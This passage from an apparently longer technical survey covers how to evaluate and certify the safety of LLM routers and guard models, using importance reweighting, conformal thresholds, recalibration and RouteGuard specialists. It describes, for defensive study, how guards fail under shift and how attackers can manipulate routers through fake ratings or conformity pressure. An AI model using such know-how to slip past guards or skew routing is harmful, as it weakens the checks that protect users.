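In the earlier two-category example, suppose the test set has 900 prompts from category A, 18 of which lead to harm, and 100 from category B, 30 of which do. If live traffic splits evenly, each A prompt gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each B prompt a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The reweighted harm rate is

(18 × 0.56 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 16%,

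which is correct for the new mix, while the unweighted score is 4.8 percent.

The new estimate is less precise because half of it depends on only 100 prompts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, quote a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

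By this rule, the reweighted test is about as informative as 360 prompts drawn from live traffic. But the rule uses only the weights, and in this example the heavily weighted B prompts also have the most variable outcomes. The actual margin of error is therefore 4.5 points, about what 250 live prompts would give. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were B prompts, the rule would give an effective sample size of 40.

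If the test set has no B prompts, the weight for B is undefined (0.5 / 0). Software that calculates weights only for the prompts it has would weight every A prompt equally and return A's harm rate of 2 percent, although the true rate is 16 percent. The effective sample size would still be the full 1,000, so it would not reveal the problem. Operators have to check coverage separately, for example by sorting a sample of live requests into the test categories and counting those that fit none.

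When requests have no category labels, an operator can estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes test prompts from live requests. If the classifier trained on equal numbers of both and gives a test prompt an 80 percent chance of being live, that prompt's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Errors in the classifier carry over into the corrected score.

### A protocol for comparing routers

Reweighting can correct one system's score, but it doesn't make a comparison between a router and a single model fair. Bhatti and Vaddina propose a four-step protocol for a fair comparison.

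The evaluator first declares which groups of requests are held out of training, so that a good result on a random split isn't mistaken for evidence about new kinds of request. The result also depends on how requests are grouped. For pairs of models on HELM Safety, the selection cost ranged from 0.013 to 0.118 across the five test rounds, and leaving out the highest round lowers the average from 0.043 to 0.024. On HarmBench, the grouping that Bhatti and Vaddina used gave a lower selection cost than every one of 200 random groupings. An evaluator could change the result considerably by trying several groupings and reporting only one.

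Next, the evaluator chooses the baseline on the training data and keeps it fixed, so that the router isn't compared with a model that no deployer could have picked. The router's settings need to be chosen the same way. When Bhatti and Vaddina chose the router's shrinkage weight on the test data, the router appeared to win at every pool size.

The evaluator may still report the hindsight baseline, but separately and labeled as a reference. Readers can then calculate the selection cost and compare the result with older benchmarks that used only a hindsight baseline. Without the label, they could mistake the baseline for a real alternative to the router.

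The last step is to publish each system's loss on every request, along with the request's group. Other researchers can then regroup the requests, reweight them to match their own traffic, or choose another baseline. Without these data, nobody else can find a mistake in the earlier steps. Having both systems' results for each request also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a router and a baseline each have harmful outcomes on 10 percent of the same 1,000 prompts. From the two rates alone, the margin of error on their difference is 2.6 percentage points. If the data show that their outcomes differ on only 20 prompts, the margin is 0.9 points.

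The protocol doesn't require evaluators to count refusals of harmless prompts or use a second judge, although both affect the conclusions on HELM Safety. Bhatti and Vaddina also don't fully follow the last step of their own protocol, since they share their result files only on request.

### Conformal routing

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit, with a stated confidence. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies this idea to a router that chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much per query.

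"Safety" has an unusual meaning here. A request is unsafe for Mixtral if Mixtral answers it incorrectly and GPT-4 answers it correctly, whether or not either answer is harmful. The violation rate is the share of unsafe requests among those the router sends to Mixtral. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier, called the gate, to estimate from the text of a request how likely it is to be safe for Mixtral.
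2. Choose a target violation rate and a confidence level, which is 90 percent in the tests.
3. Grade both models' answers to a separate calibration set. For each possible threshold, count the requests that the gate would send to Mixtral and the violations among them, then calculate an upper confidence limit for the true violation rate.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper limit doesn't exceed the target. If there is none, send everything to GPT-4.

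Suppose the target is 25 percent. If a threshold sends 100 calibration requests to Mixtral and 20 result in violations, the upper limit is about 26 percent and the threshold fails. If it sends 1,000 requests and 200 result in violations, the upper limit is about 22 percent and the threshold passes.

Uddin and Bauer tested the method on RouterBench's answers to 7,450 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and 14,042 questions from MMLU. They compared it with ordinary tuning, which picks the lowest threshold whose observed violation rate on a validation set meets the target.

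| Questions | Target | How the threshold is set | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 30% | ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| GSM8K | 30% | everything to Mixtral | 100% | 35.4% | 97% |
| MMLU | 20% | conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU | 20% | ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |
| MMLU | 20% | everything to Mixtral | 100% | 21.6% | 97% |

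Uddin and Bauer call the GSM8K result their key finding because the conformal threshold met the target there and ordinary tuning did not. But ordinary tuning sent only about 670 test questions to Mixtral, so its 31.7 percent violation rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the true rate could be within the target. All the results come from a single random split. On MMLU the target was easy, since sending everything to Mixtral exceeds it by only 1.6 points.

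The confidence level may also be slightly overstated, because it applies to each threshold separately. The algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest that passes, which may have passed by luck. Uddin and Bauer assume that the violation rate falls as the threshold rises, which held in over 99 percent of steps in their data. They mention a stricter search, from the highest threshold down, that doesn't need this assumption.

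The guarantee covers the average over requests sent to Mixtral, so the violation rate could be much higher for some subjects. The router met its target on MMLU, but for about 17 percent of all questions (0.903 × 0.191), Mixtral gave a wrong answer where GPT-4 would have been right.

To limit harm instead, an operator would relabel a request as unsafe whenever the cheap model's answer is harmful. This has to include requests where both models give harmful answers, because the original definition counts a request as safe when both models fail. Harm targets would presumably be much lower than 20 percent, which requires more data. To certify a rate of at most 1 percent with 90 percent confidence, the operator needs about 230 calibration requests above the threshold with no violations, or about 2,300 for a rate of 0.1 percent.

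A low target also requires a better gate. Uddin and Bauer show that a target α is achievable only if, at some threshold, the gate passes safe requests at least C times as often as unsafe ones, where

C = (share unsafe / share safe) × (1 − α) / α.

For Mixtral on MMLU, C is 1.10, so a weak gate is enough. If a cheap model gave harmful answers to 5 percent of requests and the target were 1 percent, C would be 5.2.

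Other conformal methods limit harm more directly. *CORA* (2026) calibrates a guard for AI agents that operate phone apps. With a target of 5 percent, the agent carried out harmful actions in 2.42 percent of 1,075 holdout cases, and the guard stepped in about 10 percent of the time. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that an LLM guard misses by choosing the guard's instructions from a fixed pool and certifying the choice on calibration data.

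*RouteNLP* (2026) describes a router that passes difficult requests up through four tiers of models. The router's violation rate fell from 7.2 percent with 100 calibration examples to 3.9 percent with 1,000.

Combining certificates for the parts of a system gives a weaker certificate for the whole, a problem that *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses. Suppose a filter and a router each have a certificate, with 90 percent confidence, that they fail on at most 2 percent of all requests. Without further information, the operator can conclude only that the two together fail on at most 4 percent of requests, with 80 percent confidence.

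These guarantees depend on exchangeability between calibration and live requests. A guarantee calibrated on the 90/10 mix of categories A and B no longer holds once the mix shifts to 50/50, and the change can't be detected from the calibration data. Changing the model's settings can also break the assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models after calibration, and found that tests with matched settings substantially overstated reliability, even when the tasks stayed the same.

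### Adjusting a guarantee for new traffic

Weighted conformal prediction combines importance weights with a conformal guarantee. The ordinary, unweighted version gives each request a set of possible labels. For a guard model, the operator scores each labeled calibration prompt by how little probability the guard gave the correct label, then finds a value q that about 90 percent of the scores don't exceed. A new prompt's set contains each label, safe or unsafe, whose score is at most q. If the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, the set includes the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the operator can pass the prompt to a stronger guard or a person.

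Tibshirani and colleagues change the calculation of q so that each calibration prompt counts in proportion to its importance weight. In the two-category example, a B prompt then counts nine times as much as an A prompt. They also give the new prompt a weight and assign it the highest possible score, which makes q more conservative when the calibration data contain few prompts like it.

The guarantee then holds if the relation between requests and correct labels stays the same, the calibration data cover every kind of live request, and the operator knows the weights. In practice, a very accurate estimate of the weights may be enough.

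Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, using a shift they had created and so knew exactly. With a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct value 90.2 percent of the time without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Using the true weights raised this share, called coverage, to 90.8 percent. Coverage still varied more between trials than it did without the shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. Even with known weights, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that any particular set can produce a threshold that misses the target.

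Leong tested an approximate version on four guard models, estimating the weights from their embeddings after a shift. It partly worked for one, a small DeBERTa-based classifier, whose coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts rose from 39.5 to 78.5 percent. Under the same shift, coverage for the other three, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, rose by at most 1.5 points and stayed below 40 percent.

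The correction failed because the classifier that estimates the weights could separate the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being live, so all the weights fell to the minimum that Leong allowed. Because the 300 weights were equal, the effective sample size was 300, the maximum, even though the weights contained no useful information. This result was falsely reassuring in the same way as the test set without B prompts.

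Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made perfect separation impossible. For a shift to public jailbreak prompts, coverage then rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. But the weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions for ShieldGemma and at 128 for both models. Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so high coverage could mean that many prompts need a second check. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the labels as well as the text and doesn't meet the method's conditions.

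*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also calculates weights from embeddings but limits how strongly the weights can affect the result. On MMLU, its coverage was consistently better than ordinary conformal prediction's when the subject changed.

Better estimates can't solve every problem. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants to answer at least a fixed share of live requests automatically, with at most a fixed share of those answers wrong. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data is enough for a certificate that works for every such shift. Certification becomes possible with further assumptions, such as that the shift affects only the proportions of known groups. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued a certificate in 583 with the true weights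 and in 8 with estimated weights, and none was wrong. When they moved from Wikipedia questions to news questions, the method issued no certificates.

Weighting also doesn't help against an attacker who changes the context around a question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), other participants' messages pressure a model into giving different answers to the same questions. Since the questions haven't changed, every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. Treating the messages as part of the request doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can write new ones after the defender has estimated the weights.

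### Recalibrating on recent traffic

An operator can also label recent requests and use them to set a new threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests this with a model that answers only when its confidence is high enough. The limit on wrong answers was 10 percent. When the instructions changed to ask for reasoning, the old threshold gave 20.3 percent wrong answers. A new threshold, set with a few hundred labeled examples, reduced this to 6.7 percent. With more formal instructions, the old threshold gave 7.8 percent, so recalibrating brought no benefit.

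*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies a guard for agents' tool calls, suggests measuring the shift first and recalibrating only when it is nearly large enough to make the old threshold exceed its limit. This avoids unnecessary labeling and interruptions, but the operator has to know how quickly errors rise with the shift. The paper also reports how the guard performed on tools absent from calibration, but its certificate doesn't cover them.

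Recalibration requires little computation because it leaves the router unchanged, but for the same reason it can't improve the router's ability to tell risky requests from harmless ones. If the gate's scores are no better than chance on a new category, the operator can meet a strict target only by sending nearly all such requests to the safer model. On GSM8K, where Uddin and Bauer's gate has an AUROC of only 0.578, the gate sent about a third of the questions to Mixtral under the conformal threshold.

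### Learning from users' feedback

Uddin and Bauer suggest extending their method to changing traffic with adaptive conformal inference, an online technique that tightens the router's threshold after each error and loosens it slightly after each success. With a target error rate of 1 percent, one error tightens the threshold as much as 99 successes loosen it, so the long-run error rate settles near the target even if traffic changes. The error rate can still be much higher for a while after a sudden shift. Updating the threshold also requires knowing whether each answer was an error, and for harm that normally requires a judge.

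Users' reactions are easier to collect, but they measure satisfaction rather than safety. Someone who asks for harmful instructions will probably prefer the model that provides them. A router trained on these preferences could therefore learn to send such requests to the less safe model. GPT-5's router learns partly from user preferences, so this risk applies to a deployed system, although other safeguards may counteract it.

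Users can also deliberately influence a router, most easily in rare categories. Suppose models A and B each receive 100 ratings a month for one kind of request, and users approve of 90 of A's answers and 80 of B's. An attacker who adds 25 negative ratings lowers A's approval to 90 / 125 = 72 percent, and a router that follows the ratings switches to B. The same 25 ratings would hardly matter in a category with 10,000 ratings a month.

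Feedback also complicates statistical guarantees because the router's earlier choices affect the data it learns from. Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the method to cases where it does, but the operator would still need to know how the data depend on the earlier choices, which is difficult when users respond strategically.

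As a precaution, the operator can base safety thresholds on a random sample that independent reviewers or judges grade, and use ratings only for quality. The operator also needs evidence about the model that the router didn't choose. Sending that model a small random share of live requests provides this evidence but exposes some users to the worse model. Shadow evaluation avoids that exposure but requires generating a second answer.

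### Sending unfamiliar requests to the safest model

If a router can't predict which model is safest for an unfamiliar request, it can send the request to the model with the best overall safety record. The router that Bhatti and Vaddina tuned for new categories did almost the same when it collapsed onto one model.

In their HELM Safety data, with all 44 models in the pool, a randomly chosen model has an average harm rate of 33.6 percent. The fallback, which is the model that looked safest on the training categories, has a rate of 11.3 percent on the held-out ones. The model that turned out to be safest over all seven categories has a rate of only 3.3 percent, but an operator could not reliably have identified it in advance.

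If the median model refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, the model with 1.62 times the median rate refuses 8.1 percent. Diverting a tenth of harmless traffic to it would raise the overall refusal rate from 5 to about 5.3 percent, or about three extra refusals per thousand requests. All of these would affect people with unusual requests, such as speakers of less common languages or specialists in a small field.

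The safest model may also be expensive. If it costs 24.5 times as much as the cheap model, which is the price ratio between GPT-4 and Mixtral, sending it a tenth of requests costs 0.9 + 0.1 × 24.5 = 3.35 times as much as using the cheap model throughout. The method also works only if the detector recognises unfamiliar requests.

### Adding a specialist to RouteGuard

When labeled examples of a new threat exist, an operator can extend the system instead of diverting requests. Mo and colleagues tested this with RouteGuard by introducing its five domains one after another. For each new domain, they trained another small specialist and left the earlier ones unchanged. They then updated the router on 20 percent of the data, drawn from all the domains introduced so far. For comparison, they fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models of three sizes on the same sequence of domains.

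The single guards got worse at identifying categories of harm as they learned new domains, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance. Mo and colleagues show these results only in a graph. The comparison may favor RouteGuard, because its router was trained on examples from the old domains at every update, while the single guards were apparently trained only on the new one. A single guard might forget less if its training included the same sample of old data.

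In a separate test, the benefit of adding a specialist depended on the domain. On agent safety, a small specialist had an average F1 across categories of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single guard of the same size and 83.1 for a single guard with 8 billion parameters. On social risks, the small specialist scored 70.7, below the larger single guard's 74.2. Larger specialists were hardly better than small ones, so adding a domain requires relatively little training.

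Most of the remaining work is labeling. Once all five domains are in place, 20 percent of the training data is about 4,100 conversations, and the new specialist needs its own examples as well. Mo and colleagues don't report how much computation the expansion takes or how many harmless conversations the expanded system flags. A new specialist can only add flags, since a flag from any one specialist is enough to flag a conversation, and the updated router may also treat old kinds of request differently. The operator therefore has to test the whole system again after each expansion.
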